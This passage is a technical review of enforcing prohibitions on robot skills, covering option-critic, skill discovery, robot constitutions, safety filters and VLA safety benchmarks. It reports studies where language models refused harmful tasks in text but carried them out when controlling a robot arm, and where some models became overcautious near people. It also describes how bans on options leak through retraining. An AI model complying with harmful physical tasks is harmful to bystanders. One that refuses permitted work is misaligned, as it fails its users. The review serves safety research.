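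Some acts can be recognised only once they are complete. The merchant hasn't missed the deadline until sunset, and a car that moves right and speeds up hasn't overtaken on the right until it is past the other vehicle. An automaton can record how far such an act has progressed, and an agent can learn in training not to finish it. But a monitor that waits for the final label reports the violation too late to prevent it. To intervene earlier, it has to predict what the agent will do next, and a permitted act may begin with the same steps as a forbidden one.

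Acts defined by intention are even harder to recognise in behaviour. A shopper who forgets to pay and one who steals may make the same movements. The taxi's record shows that it put off the pick-up until evening, but not that it did so because of the speeding exception. An engineer could look for evidence by removing the exception, retraining the taxi and seeing whether it still delays. Stit logic doesn't settle whether an act was intended, because an agent can see to it that something happens without intending it. The rule about tea avoids this problem because the owners want the tea kept away from the child whatever the robot is trying to do.

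### Notice beforehand and coverage afterwards

Options still give the owners advance notice, which recognition alone doesn't. When the high-level policy selects "carry the cup to the table", the owners have about twenty seconds' notice of where the cup is going. Someone can refuse the whole trip while the cup is still in the kitchen, and the robot can wait there. A supervisor that checks single motor commands may have a fiftieth of a second to object, with the arm already moving, and blocking one command leaves the robot with no instruction for where to put the tea.

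Recognising acts in the robot's behaviour makes it possible to forbid acts that don't correspond to any single option. The owners can add a rule about dogs without designing a dog-avoiding version of every skill. A monitor can apply the rule at once, although the robot may need retraining to obey it well. The rule still applies after an engineer retrains a controller, and it can cover an act that spans several skills, such as overtaking on the right. Besides recording that the robot finished carrying the cup to the table, the log can record that the cup passed within 30 cm of a person nine seconds into the trip.

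The two approaches can work together, as they do in probabilistic option shielding, where a logic program recognises unsafe steps and a critic learns from its outputs to score whole options. For a norm about histories, the critic would also need the automaton's state. But errors in the labels carry over to the critic's scores. If the labelling function never detects a child sitting on the floor, the critic will learn to score carrying tea over the child as safe.

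## Do skills that a system learns for itself still match types of act?

A norm over options works only if somebody knows what each option does. When engineers write the options by hand, as they did for the highway car, they decide what each one does. Many systems learn their options instead, and the designer chooses only the quantity that training increases. Whether "option 3" then corresponds to anything people would forbid depends on that quantity.

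### Options trained to earn reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced an influential method of this kind. The designer sets the number of options, say eight, and the agent learns each option's controller and termination condition from the task's ordinary reward. Every option can start in any state, so a reader can't tell what an option is for from its initiation set.

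The controllers learn much as an ordinary policy does. Training makes a command more likely if it leads to more reward over the whole future, including whatever happens after the option ends. To learn when to stop, the agent compares carrying on with choosing again. The value of arriving in state $s'$ with option $o$ running is

$$U(o, s') = Q(s', o) - \beta_o(s')\,A(s', o), \qquad A(s', o) = Q(s', o) - V(s').$$

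Here $Q(s', o)$ is the expected reward from continuing with $o$, and $V(s')$ is the expected reward if the high-level policy chooses again. Training raises the termination probability $\beta_o(s')$ when the difference $A$ is negative, because the agent then gains by stopping, and lowers it when $A$ is positive.

Both rules depend only on reward. If an engineer swapped the controllers, termination conditions and selection probabilities of options 3 and 5, the robot would behave exactly as before and earn the same reward, so training does not favour either numbering. If the engineer trains the robot twice from different random starting points, "option 3" may do different things each time.

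Reward also leaves open how to divide the behaviour. The serving robot could take the cup to the table with one option, or use one option for the first half of the trip and another for the second half. If the route is the same, so is the reward. A penalty for passing tea over the child would change the route, but it wouldn't make "passing over the child" a separate option. (The penalty on unpredictable reward that Jain and colleagues add doesn't do so either.)

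Learned options sometimes look like things a person would name. In the grid of four rooms, Bacon and colleagues' options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for going up and the other for going down. But these distinctions matter for earning reward. Whether the cup passes 25 or 35 cm from a child makes almost no difference to how soon the tea arrives, so training is unlikely to put an option's boundary between those distances.

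### Skills trained to be different

In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent learns skills before it has any task. The method in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) picks a skill code $z$ at random and lets the robot act on it for a while. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the robot visits and estimates the probability $q(z \mid s)$ that skill $z$ was running. Klissarov and colleagues derive the reward for each step as

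$$r^z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of picking $z$ in the first place. With ten equally likely skills, a step earns $\log 10$, or about 2.3, if the discriminator is certain of the right skill. It earns 0 if the discriminator can only guess, and less than 0 if the state looks more typical of other skills. Training therefore sends different skills to different states.

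Skills can differ from one another in ways that don't help the owners enforce their rule. Suppose the robot learns two skills. In one outcome, skill 1 always takes the tea round the sofa and skill 2 always takes it over the child. In another, skill 1 goes to the table and skill 2 to the window, and each passes over someone in half its runs. If the discriminator can always tell the skills apart, both outcomes receive a reward of $\log 2$ per step. Deleting skill 2 would enforce the rule in the first outcome, but in the second the owners would have to delete both skills. The method also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while staying recognisable, which if anything favours the outcome with mixed routes.

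*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes a related criticism of the same measure, which can rank two sets of skills equally even when one explores much better. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that the reward is higher in familiar states, where the skills are already easy to tell apart, than in new ones. The skills an agent learns can therefore depend on where it happened to go early in training.

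A reward for diversity can encourage a forbidden act, because a skill that carries tea over a child differs from skills that don't. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) describes a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in all directions, when people would have preferred it to run without flipping over.

### One-step options and all-purpose options

Klissarov and colleagues describe two common failures of option-critic: every option shrinks to a single step, or the agent uses one option for everything.

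The formula for $U$ explains why options shrink. If the high-level policy always picks the best option, $V(s')$ equals the highest of the options' values, so $A$ can never be positive. Training therefore never pushes an option to last longer, and it shortens the option whenever another has a higher estimated value, even if the estimate is wrong. In practice the high-level policy makes a few random choices, which gives the best option a slight advantage, but options shrink anyway. Bacon and colleagues also point out that an agent can solve any MDP with primitive actions alone, so reward gives it no lasting reason to keep longer options.

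An all-purpose option can earn as much reward as specialised ones, because each controller is a complete policy. If one controller improves early, the high-level policy picks it more often, so it gets more training and the others fall further behind.

Either failure makes a norm over the list of options useless. With one-step options, the high-level policy in effect chooses primitive actions, so if the owners ban option 3, the robot can make nearly the same movement with options 1, 4 and 7. With an all-purpose option, the owners can only permit everything the robot does or stop it altogether.

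The usual remedy is a deliberation cost, a small penalty $\eta$ that the agent receives whenever an option ends. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justify it by the time and computation an agent spends on choosing. The penalty changes $A$ to $A + \eta$ in the termination rule, so training makes an option more likely to stop only where choosing again is better by more than $\eta$.

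Harb and colleagues tested this on Atari games. Without the cost, the probability of termination quickly rose to 100%. With it, options in the maze game Amidar lasted a long time and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had a decision to make. A moderate cost also improved play. In Amidar, the final score rose from 512 with no cost to 880 with $\eta = 0.02$.

But longer options aren't necessarily better ones, as Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, found in a version of the four rooms. They compared several ways of setting the cost:

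| Cost of ending an option | Average length of an option, in steps | Changes of option per episode | Steps to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 7.4 | 27 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 30 |
| Larger for short-lived options | 27 | 1.0 | 69 |
| Based on how much better the option is than its best rival | 3.0 | 5.0 | 19 |

The cost that depends on duration produced options long enough to resemble acts, but the agent took more than twice as long to reach the goal. The cost based on rivals, which Ammoura and colleagues propose, gave the shortest routes, but its options lasted only three steps. They say their results are not evidence that the options have specialised in meaning. A deliberation cost gives the owners fewer and longer options to consider, but it contains no information about which differences between options matter to a norm.

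### A new choice at every step

In offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings how to reach any goal it might later be given. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) note in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that hierarchical methods in this field typically choose a new option at every time step instead of trying to make each one last. This avoids having to define a termination condition. The hierarchy still helps, because the low-level controller can aim for a nearby waypoint instead of a distant goal.

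The high-level policy no longer commits to a skill. When the serving robot's policy had to run "carry the cup to the table" to the end, one choice determined which controller would run for the whole trip, so the owners had a single choice to refuse. A policy that chooses again 50 times a second makes 1,000 choices on the same trip, and none of them determines where the cup will be half a second later.

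The mathematics shows how little of the option remains. If the high-level policy $\pi_h$ draws a new option $\omega$ at every step, given the state $s$ and the goal $g$, and the controller $\pi_l$ then draws a command, the probability of command $a$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \int \pi_l(a \mid s, \omega)\,\pi_h(\omega \mid s, g)\,d\omega.$$

A robot that makes a new choice at every step follows an ordinary policy, which depends only on the state and the goal, so it doesn't keep track of which option it was running. Under call-and-return, its next command also depends on the option already running. A robot halfway across the room might then drive on or turn back, depending on what it set out to do.

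Choosing so often does have one advantage for the owners, because software can block an option mid-trip, as soon as the child crawls into the way. But the norm would then really apply to motor commands again. A designer who wants the system to commit to its choices again can hold each one for a fixed period, as ITES does for 20 steps, but elapsed time then determines where one option ends and the next begins.

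### Skills without a list

Wibault and colleagues' options are also continuous. Each is a point on the surface of a many-dimensional sphere, and the high-level policy draws points from a continuous distribution. The options therefore don't form a list from which one could be removed. Forbidding a single point achieves nothing, because the policy would almost never draw exactly that point, and nearby points produce nearly the same behaviour.

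The owners could forbid a region of codes instead, but the right region depends on where the robot is. Suppose the code is a direction of travel and the robot drives in a straight line. If the child is 2 metres away, keeping the cup at least 30 cm from the child rules out about 17 degrees of directions. At 1 metre it rules out about 35 degrees, and from the other side of the room it rules out entirely different directions. To calculate the region, the software needs the child's position and the path the cup would take under each code, and with that information it could apply the rule directly to the route.

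Real codes are harder to interpret than directions. Wibault and colleagues train theirs so that situations calling for similar movements get similar codes, which lets a robot reuse at one corner what it learned at another. But the owners need codes that are similar when the type of act is similar. Moving a cup forward over a carpet and over a child can take the same commands, so both movements would tend to get the same code.

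Checking a continuous set of skills is also difficult. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, sampled 2,000 skills to see what their simulated agents had learned. This gives a good picture of typical behaviour, but if one skill in 10,000 led to a forbidden act, a random sample of that size would miss it 82% of the time. A high-level policy that earned more reward with that skill could learn to use it on every trip.

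### The ban stays put while the behaviour moves

Even a short, discrete list of options may change in meaning if the robot keeps learning. Suppose the serving robot has learned eight options by option-critic, and its owners watch each one run 100 times. Under option 3, the robot drives straight to the table in 700 commands and passes over the child in 90 runs. Under option 5, it goes round the sofa in 1,000 commands and passes over the child in one run. The owners ban option 3 and let the robot keep training, with a reward of 1 for a delivered cup and $\gamma = 0.999$.

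The ban has removed an option, but where the two routes divide, the direct one is still worth about 0.50 and the detour about 0.37. Option 5's controller is slightly random, so it sometimes drives part of the way along the direct route and earns a little more reward. Training makes the commands that led it there more likely, and over many trips option 5 learns to drive the direct route.

| Stage | Option 3 | Option 5 | Trips that pass over the child |
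|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | direct route | round the sofa | 90%, using option 3 |
| Just after the ban | direct route, banned | round the sofa | 1%, using option 5 |
| After more training | direct route, banned | direct route | 90%, using option 5 |

According to the log, the robot has not used option 3 since the ban, but it has learned to take the direct route again without it. The robot is not concealing anything, because the same reward for speed led it to learn the route both times. If the options share a neural network, option 3 may meanwhile have changed into something harmless, and the owners would then be forbidding harmless behaviour.

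This case is invented, and a large enough penalty on the forbidden steps could prevent it, but researchers who train hierarchies already face the underlying problem. Klissarov and colleagues explain that as a controller learns, a high-level choice recorded in the past may no longer lead to the same behaviour. HIRO, one algorithm they describe, relabels the old records to compensate. A ban on option 3 can go out of date in the same way, and someone would have to relabel it too.

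Experiments also suggest that an option's contents can change easily. Ammoura and colleagues trained agents with four options to guide a ball through a maze, then moved the goal. All ten agents trained with their method learned to reach the new goal reliably within 250 further episodes, still using four options. The agents may have recovered partly by choosing differently among the old options, but the controllers could also change.

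Freezing the controllers after an inspection prevents drift, and the high-level policy can still learn which skills to use. But the robot can't improve a clumsy skill or adapt it to new furniture while the controllers are frozen, and the owners have to inspect them again every time an engineer unfreezes them.

### Tying skills to goals, demonstrations and preferences

Researchers have several ways to give skills a more stable meaning. The simplest is to give each option its own goal. If option 5 earns reward only for getting the cup to the table, retraining won't change what the skill is for, because the definition of success stays the same. Klissarov and colleagues survey methods in which software can pick out such goals itself, for example by finding doorways and other bottlenecks.

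But a goal fixes only where a skill ends. Hussonnois and colleagues illustrate this with a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. They criticize their own earlier method for the same reason. It used human preferences to choose which places a robot should learn to reach. The learned skills ended in safe places, but some took the robot through unsafe areas on the way.

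Demonstrations show the whole route, including how to hold the glass, but they are expensive to collect and don't necessarily settle what counts as one skill. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that most methods extract skills from recordings without supervision, so the software determines where one skill ends and the next begins. Its method instead learns skills from a crowd's preferences and aims to preserve the criteria that the crowd's members share.

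In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, people compare two whole stretches of behaviour at a time and say which they prefer, and a network learns to predict their preferences. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of the predicted preference and a measure of diversity. Hussonnois and colleagues tested this in a simulated room with four hazardous areas, mostly using software to simulate the human answers. A high-level policy with no information about the hazards then used the learned skills to reach random goals.

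| Skills trained for | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Diversity and preferences together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Adding preferences nearly halved the safety cost while hardly affecting the robot's ability to reach its goals. This is good evidence that some of a skill's safety can transfer to a new task. But the remaining safety cost is far from zero, and the weighted sum still allows an unsafe route if its other benefits are large enough. The result also depends on how many comparisons people are willing to make. With only 40, the skills were about as badly aligned as those trained for diversity alone.

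Yang's method replaces the human judge with a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) that scores states by how well they fit human intentions. The simulated robots learned to stop flipping and rolling and to avoid hazardous areas. Because the model scores states, this approach suits hazards visible at a single moment better than acts that take time.

### Skills trained on human labels

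*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) comes closest to what a norm needs. In its method, a person watches short stretches of behaviour and labels each one, for example as "running", "kicking the ball" or "irrelevant". A network learns to predict these labels. Part of each skill's code then specifies a label, and the robot earns more reward when the network assigns that label to its behaviour. The training objective therefore refers to human categories, unlike the objectives in option-critic and ordinary skill discovery.

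Training skills on labels seems to work better than training them on preferences when there are many categories. Hussonnois and colleagues divided a simulated room into as many as 16 target areas, each with its own label. Skills trained on labels covered the areas fairly evenly, while skills trained on preferences covered them less well when there were four or more.

The labelling also roughly indicates how rarely a learning robot does anything on a person's list. Each simulated robot had four relevant tasks, such as running or hopping. When the software randomly chose stretches of behaviour for labelling, only 15% showed a relevant task for one robot, and only 2% for another. A better selection method raised the share above half for all four robots.

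Most of the labels in these experiments came from software. The researchers labelled 400 stretches themselves in about 20 minutes and disagreed with the software on 30% of them. Some of the disagreement was random variation, and some came from borderline cases, such as a path that ended just outside a target area. The skills learned from the researchers' labels still looked similar to those learned from the software's. But borderline cases matter more for a prohibition than for choosing a variety of skills.

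Each stretch of behaviour also gets only one label, even when several descriptions are true of it. If the robot carries hot tea over a child's head, a labeller who must pick the best-fitting category might well choose "carrying a cup to the table", and training would then reward the robot for repeating the behaviour under that label.

The experiments also don't show whether a skill keeps its label through further training. Hussonnois and colleagues trained the skills further on particular tasks, but they scored the results by task reward. The network that predicts labels could detect drift, such as option 5 starting to do what option 3 used to do, if the labels had included "carrying a hot drink over someone" and a stretch of behaviour could have more than one label. But the ban would then apply to the label that the network gives the behaviour, regardless of which option produced it.

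## Do skills named in ordinary language solve the problem on robots?

On several current robots, the name of a skill is a one-sentence instruction, such as "pick up the knife". A planning model serves as the high-level policy. It uses observations of the room to work out the steps of a task, then generates an instruction that selects the skill for the next step. A vision-language-action model (VLA), the low-level controller, turns that instruction into continuous motion.

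Google's latest robot models divide the work this way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, and a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. The planner works out the steps, has the VLA carry them out and tracks progress until the task is done. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can declare any VLA as a tool for the planner to call.

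A single network can also do both jobs. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) classifies π0.5 as a hierarchical VLA of this kind because the model writes a sub-task before it generates the commands. Other robots add a third level. On the humanoid in *CLIFT* (2026), a Gemini VLA sets target angles for the arms and hands and a target velocity for the lower body. A separate learned controller converts these into commands for every joint.

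### Skills and prohibitions in the same words

Skills named in ordinary language look like the best case for norms over options. The skill "hand the knife to the child" and the prohibition "never hand a knife to a child" use the same words, so a model that can interpret one can compare it with the other. The owners don't need a separate skill for every combination of hot or cold, near or far. They can add a rule about dogs by typing it, and the planner can generate a more careful instruction, such as "carry the cup to the table, going round the sofa".

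The owners can't ban a skill named in language just by deleting one sentence, though. If they delete "pick up the knife", the planner can still write "grasp the bread knife by its handle". The ban has to cover every instruction that means the same thing, so something has to check the meaning of each instruction the planner writes.

The sentence also specifies less than an option does. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, define a VLA as a policy

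$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l),$$

which gives the probability of command $a_t$ given the sentence $l$ and everything the robot has observed so far, $o_{\le t}$. Most VLAs learn this policy by imitating demonstrations that come with written descriptions. In effect, "carry the cup to the table" means to the VLA whatever the demonstrators did under that description. If nobody was sitting on the floor in the demonstrations, they contain no example of keeping the cup away from a child.

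The sentence describing a skill doesn't specify when the skill may start or should stop, so the planner has to decide both. Hansen and Xu tested how well ER 2 finds a given moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is long enough to overfill a cup, and a robot that receives 50 commands a second would receive 48 in that time.

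### Constitutions for robots

A robot constitution is a list of written rules that a model consults when it judges or chooses an action. In March 2025, Google DeepMind released a method for generating such rules automatically from real-world data, along with a set of tests called ASIMOV. The tests describe undesirable situations based on photographs of real scenes and on hospital reports of injuries. With the best generated constitution, a model's judgements agreed with people's in 84.3% of cases, more often than with human-written rules or none. That score measures only judgements about described situations, not how a robot would move.

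*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos and questions about physical limits. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give an example close to the serving robot's rule, asking whether a model knows that a hot cup of coffee should not be handed to a child. One part of the benchmark tests whether models can judge how severe an injury would be, another whether they notice danger developing in a video, and a third whether they follow the rules they are given for a particular robot body, such as limits on force or reach.

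The models did worst on rules about the robot's body. According to *ARC* (2026), all the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke these constraints at least 30% of the time. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which presents ASIMOV-2.0, also found that small models and models with little time to think typically did worse. This matters for robots because a planner that deliberates for ten seconds can't respond in time to a child crawling towards the arm.

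Those models are now more than a year old, and Google reports that ER 2 does significantly better at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The newest version of the tests, ASIMOV-Agentic, also comes closer to testing the decision that a norm over options concerns. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. It still tests only which skills the planner starts, so it can't detect leakage.

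Engineers can also write the rules as formal conditions and check them while the robot works. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks some conditions before each action and others after it. At the first violation it halts the robot and rejects every later action. But if an action is "carry the cup to the table", the second check happens when the cup is already on the table, so this is again the end-state reading, applied once per skill.

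### Judging in words and controlling an arm

A good score on safety questions is useful only if the model applies the same judgement when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested whether models do this by giving them harmful tasks both as text requests and as jobs for a robot arm.

| How the model received the task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Text, as a user's request | 73% |
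| Text, as a request to a robot | 84% |
| Writing code to control the robot | 25% |
| Choosing positions for the robot's hand | 19% |
| Controlling the arm's joints | 19% |

Missing information doesn't explain why the models refused less often on robots than in text. Given the same list of objects, they refused a task with a brick in 68 of 70 text samples framed as requests to a robot, but in none of the trials in one version of the robot test. On a physical robot, six of the models together refused 18% of 612 trials. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 76% and 100% of the text requests, but refused none of their 201 trials on the robot.

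In these tests the models controlled the arm directly instead of sending sentences to a VLA, so the figures may not carry over to a system like ER 2. A planner that only writes instructions is doing something closer to answering in text, and *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) suggests why that might help. It found that a model could recognise a hazard when asked about it, but the program running the robot only ever prompted the model for the next motion. The paper proposes asking the model separately, before anything moves, whether to proceed.

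Named skills provide a natural time to ask that question, since each new instruction is a decision that takes effect only when the VLA starts. But the evidence for the remedy is thin, because it comes from one model on one robot, and the check used only recorded images from the start of each task. A hazard that appears halfway through a skill would need another check.

General-purpose models that control robots also differ widely in how much harm they cause. Zhu and colleagues measured harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92% across six models, and found that some models became too cautious when people were present. Owners who replace one planner with another may therefore get a robot that behaves very differently, even under the same constitution.

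A planner's refusal must also stop the arm from acting. If the planner declines to hand over the knife and sends no instruction, the VLA should keep still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that VLAs can start tasks that nobody asked for. In all four approaches to the problem that it examined, the policy did not represent whether it had been asked to do anything. Leaving the instruction blank is therefore not a reliable way to forbid a skill, and the software may have to stop the motors itself.

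### Does the movement match the sentence?

Suppose the planner always writes an acceptable instruction. The remaining question is whether the VLA does what the sentence says, and nothing forbidden besides.

Wulff and colleagues tried to train for the first of these. They used recordings of a robot arm pushing coloured blocks around a table, in which people had captioned each stretch of movement with phrases such as "move the green circle near to the green star". One model wrote the instructions, a small VLA generated movements eight steps at a time, and a third network scored how well each instruction matched the movement that followed. The researchers sampled several pairs of instructions and movements for each scene and trained the system to prefer the best-matched pair to the worst.

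The training brought no clear improvement. The movements' average error relative to the recordings was 0.163 with the new method and 0.164 with ordinary supervised training, while results varied by about 0.04. The instructions' score on a common measure of word overlap with the human captions fell from 0.405 to 0.300, although a measure of similarity in meaning hardly changed. None of these figures directly measures whether an instruction matches its own movement, since each compares either the movement or the instruction with a human recording.

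The base system was also weak. Even with human-written instructions, the directions of its movements had almost no correlation with the recorded ones on average, so better wording could do little. The new training also updated only the model that writes the instructions. If the VLA carries a cup of tea over a child, this kind of training could at best make the planner describe the movement more accurately. The more accurate log would be useful to the owners, but the cup would still pass over the child.

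*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on forbidden side effects. It tests 24 VLAs on ordinary, permitted instructions, using two standard sets of simulated tasks, unmodified, one on a tabletop (LIBERO) and one in a kitchen (RoboCasa). It checks every run against up to eight safety conditions. A run fails if, for example, the robot presses on the furniture with more than 200 newtons, moves an object it had no reason to touch by more than 5 mm, or tilts something it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. The benchmark drops any condition that a task requires the robot to break, such as the tilt limit when it puts a bottle in a wine rack.

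| VLA | Tasks | Runs that succeeded | Runs with no violation | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17% |
| π0.5 | tabletop | 96.6% | 77.6% | 22% |
| π0.5 | kitchen | 42.3% | 51.2% | 47% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% |

VLA-Adapter had the best safety record on the tabletop. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but it was no safer. Fan and colleagues point out that current training does not penalise unsafe paths to the goal.

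These violations are leaks, but many are minor. No people appear in the scenes, and pushing a salt shaker 6 mm counts as a violation. The violation rates depend on where the limits are set, though moderate changes to the limits mostly didn't alter the ranking of the VLAs. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every VLA violated a condition. The task may be impossible without contact, or the limit may be too strict for it. A small trial on a real arm, which checked only two kinds of condition, found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs.

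How long a violation lasts affects whether a planner could catch it. Contact forces typically exceeded the limit for one control step on the tabletop and four in the kitchen, which is at most about a fifth of a second. A planner that locates events to within a second would be too slow to stop these violations. A tilted cup usually stayed tilted for dozens of steps, so a planner watching the video would have a better chance of noticing it.

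Training the VLA itself did help. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful runs by π0.5 from the same starting point, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. On 200 new tabletop episodes, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The instructions stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from a change in how the model carried them out.

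*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes people, at least as simulated hands. It tested eight VLAs on moving around clutter and around hands holding objects, and two other models on recognising unsafe instructions. Training on varied, collision-free demonstrations made the VLAs' movements safer, but they still often failed at their tasks. Because no model was tested on both skills, the results can't show how often a complete robot accepts a safe instruction and then hits a hand.

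### A filter beneath the skill

Engineers can also leave the VLA as it is and correct its commands, much as the highway car's software limits its controllers. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEGIS, a filter between the VLA and the robot that does this.

AEGIS first has to find out what to avoid. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". Other software finds that object in the image, uses depth cameras to locate it in space and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's gripper. Let $h(x)$ be the distance between the two, where $x$ describes their positions and orientations. The VLA requests a command $u_{\text{vla}}$, and the filter sends the robot

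$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{vla}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

which is the command closest to the VLA's that satisfies a limit on how fast the gap may shrink. Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the gap changes, and Hu and colleagues set $\alpha(h) = 10h$ per second. A function $h$ used in this way is called a control barrier function.

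Suppose the VLA drives the gripper straight at the carton at 20 cm per second. With a gap of 5 cm, the limit is 50 cm per second, so the filter changes nothing. At 1 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and the filter halves the speed. At 1 mm the limit is 1 cm per second. A gap that starts at $h(0)$ is at least $h(0)e^{-10t}$ after $t$ seconds, so it never reaches zero. When the gripper moves without turning, the filter reduces only the part of the movement that closes the gap, so the gripper can still move past the carton.

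This gives a theorem that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if it starts clear, AEGIS has identified the right obstacle, and the ellipsoids completely enclose the real objects. The limit applies at every command, as the path reading requires.

To test it, Hu and colleagues took 16 tabletop tasks and placed everyday objects near the target or in the robot's path. They ran 1,600 episodes with π0.5 as the VLA. In one version the robot could only move its gripper from place to place, and in the other it could also rotate the gripper.

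| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision, no rotation | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Runs without a collision, with rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed, no rotation | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Tasks completed, with rotation | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Avoiding collisions also helped the robot complete its tasks, partly because it no longer knocked obstacles into places where they hid the target. The exception was the longest tasks with rotation, where the share of runs without a collision rose from 16.5% to 59.8% but the share completed fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the robot into positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as holding its arm unusually high, and that the VLA may fail to recover from them.

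Despite the theorem, the robot still collided in 22% of runs without rotation and 31% with it. Hu and colleagues mostly blame failures of the assumptions about perception, where the vision-language model named the wrong object or the software underestimated the object's size. To remove errors, the software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which can also remove part of the object. The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the arm, so an elbow can still hit something. On a humanoid like the one in *CLIFT*, a filter on the VLA's targets would have even less control, because another learned controller decides how the whole body moves to reach them.

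### Handing over a spoon or a knife

A geometric filter can express a prohibition if measured positions and movements show when the robot is about to break it. For example, to keep a cup 30 cm from a child, an engineer could subtract 30 cm from the distance $h$ and let the filter steer the cup away whichever skill was running. In principle, other smooth functions of the robot's state could limit how far a cup tilts. AEGIS would need changes first, because it avoids one obstacle at a time and its gripper ellipsoid has a fixed size, so a large object in the gripper might stick out.

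Handing a knife to a child is different, because the movement can be identical to handing over a spoon. If the filter keeps the gripper away from the child's hand, the robot can't deliver either object, and if it allows the spoon, it also allows the knife. *HazardArena* (2026) tests VLAs with pairs of tasks like these. In one pair, the robot uses the same pick-and-place skill to put a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop, and only the stovetop placement is dangerous.

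Someone could connect the filter to a model that recognises objects, as Brunke and colleagues did for water and laptops, and have it enforce a rule such as "while holding a knife, stay a metre from children". This would stop the robot from handing a child the knife, but the robot could still put the knife on a low table and leave, and the child could pick it up. The rule would also interfere with taking a knife away from a child. The robot would be inside the forbidden metre as soon as it gripped the handle, and the filter's guarantee holds only if the robot starts outside the forbidden zone.

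Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, use the knife and the child as an example of the harm they want to prevent, and look for it inside the VLA. They generate sentences about one concept at a time, such as "gasoline" or "knife", record the network's internal activity for each sentence, and extract a direction that represents the concept. When the robot receives an instruction, software estimates how strongly each concept is active, $z_i$, and adds them up:

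$$s = \sum_i w_i \lvert z_i \rvert,$$

where $w_i$ is a harmfulness weight between 0 and 1 that a language model assigns to the concept. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the software weakens the most harmful concepts before the VLA turns its internal state into motion.

This method can distinguish a knife from a spoon, which distances alone can't do. But the formula adds up separate concepts and has no term for the relation between them. "Give the knife to the child" and "take the knife from the child" involve the same knife and child, so they could receive similar scores unless the network's internal activity happens to differ enough for other reasons. Wen and colleagues' example sentences for "gasoline" include moving a can away from a heater for safety.

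A planner that reads whole sentences can distinguish giving from taking, so the knife rule belongs at its level. Handing over the knife is the purpose of the skill, and the purpose is usually in the instruction. Carrying tea over a child happens on the way to the table, so it never appears there. But even for the knife rule, the planner needs more than the sentence. "Put the knife on the table" is harmless in most rooms, and the planner has to detect that this table is low and that a child is standing next to it.

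Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Layered safeguards help most when they fail in different cases. If the same vision-language model both checks the instructions and determines what the filter avoids, and it misclassifies the child as a cushion, the planner will approve the trip and the filter will not block the route over the child.
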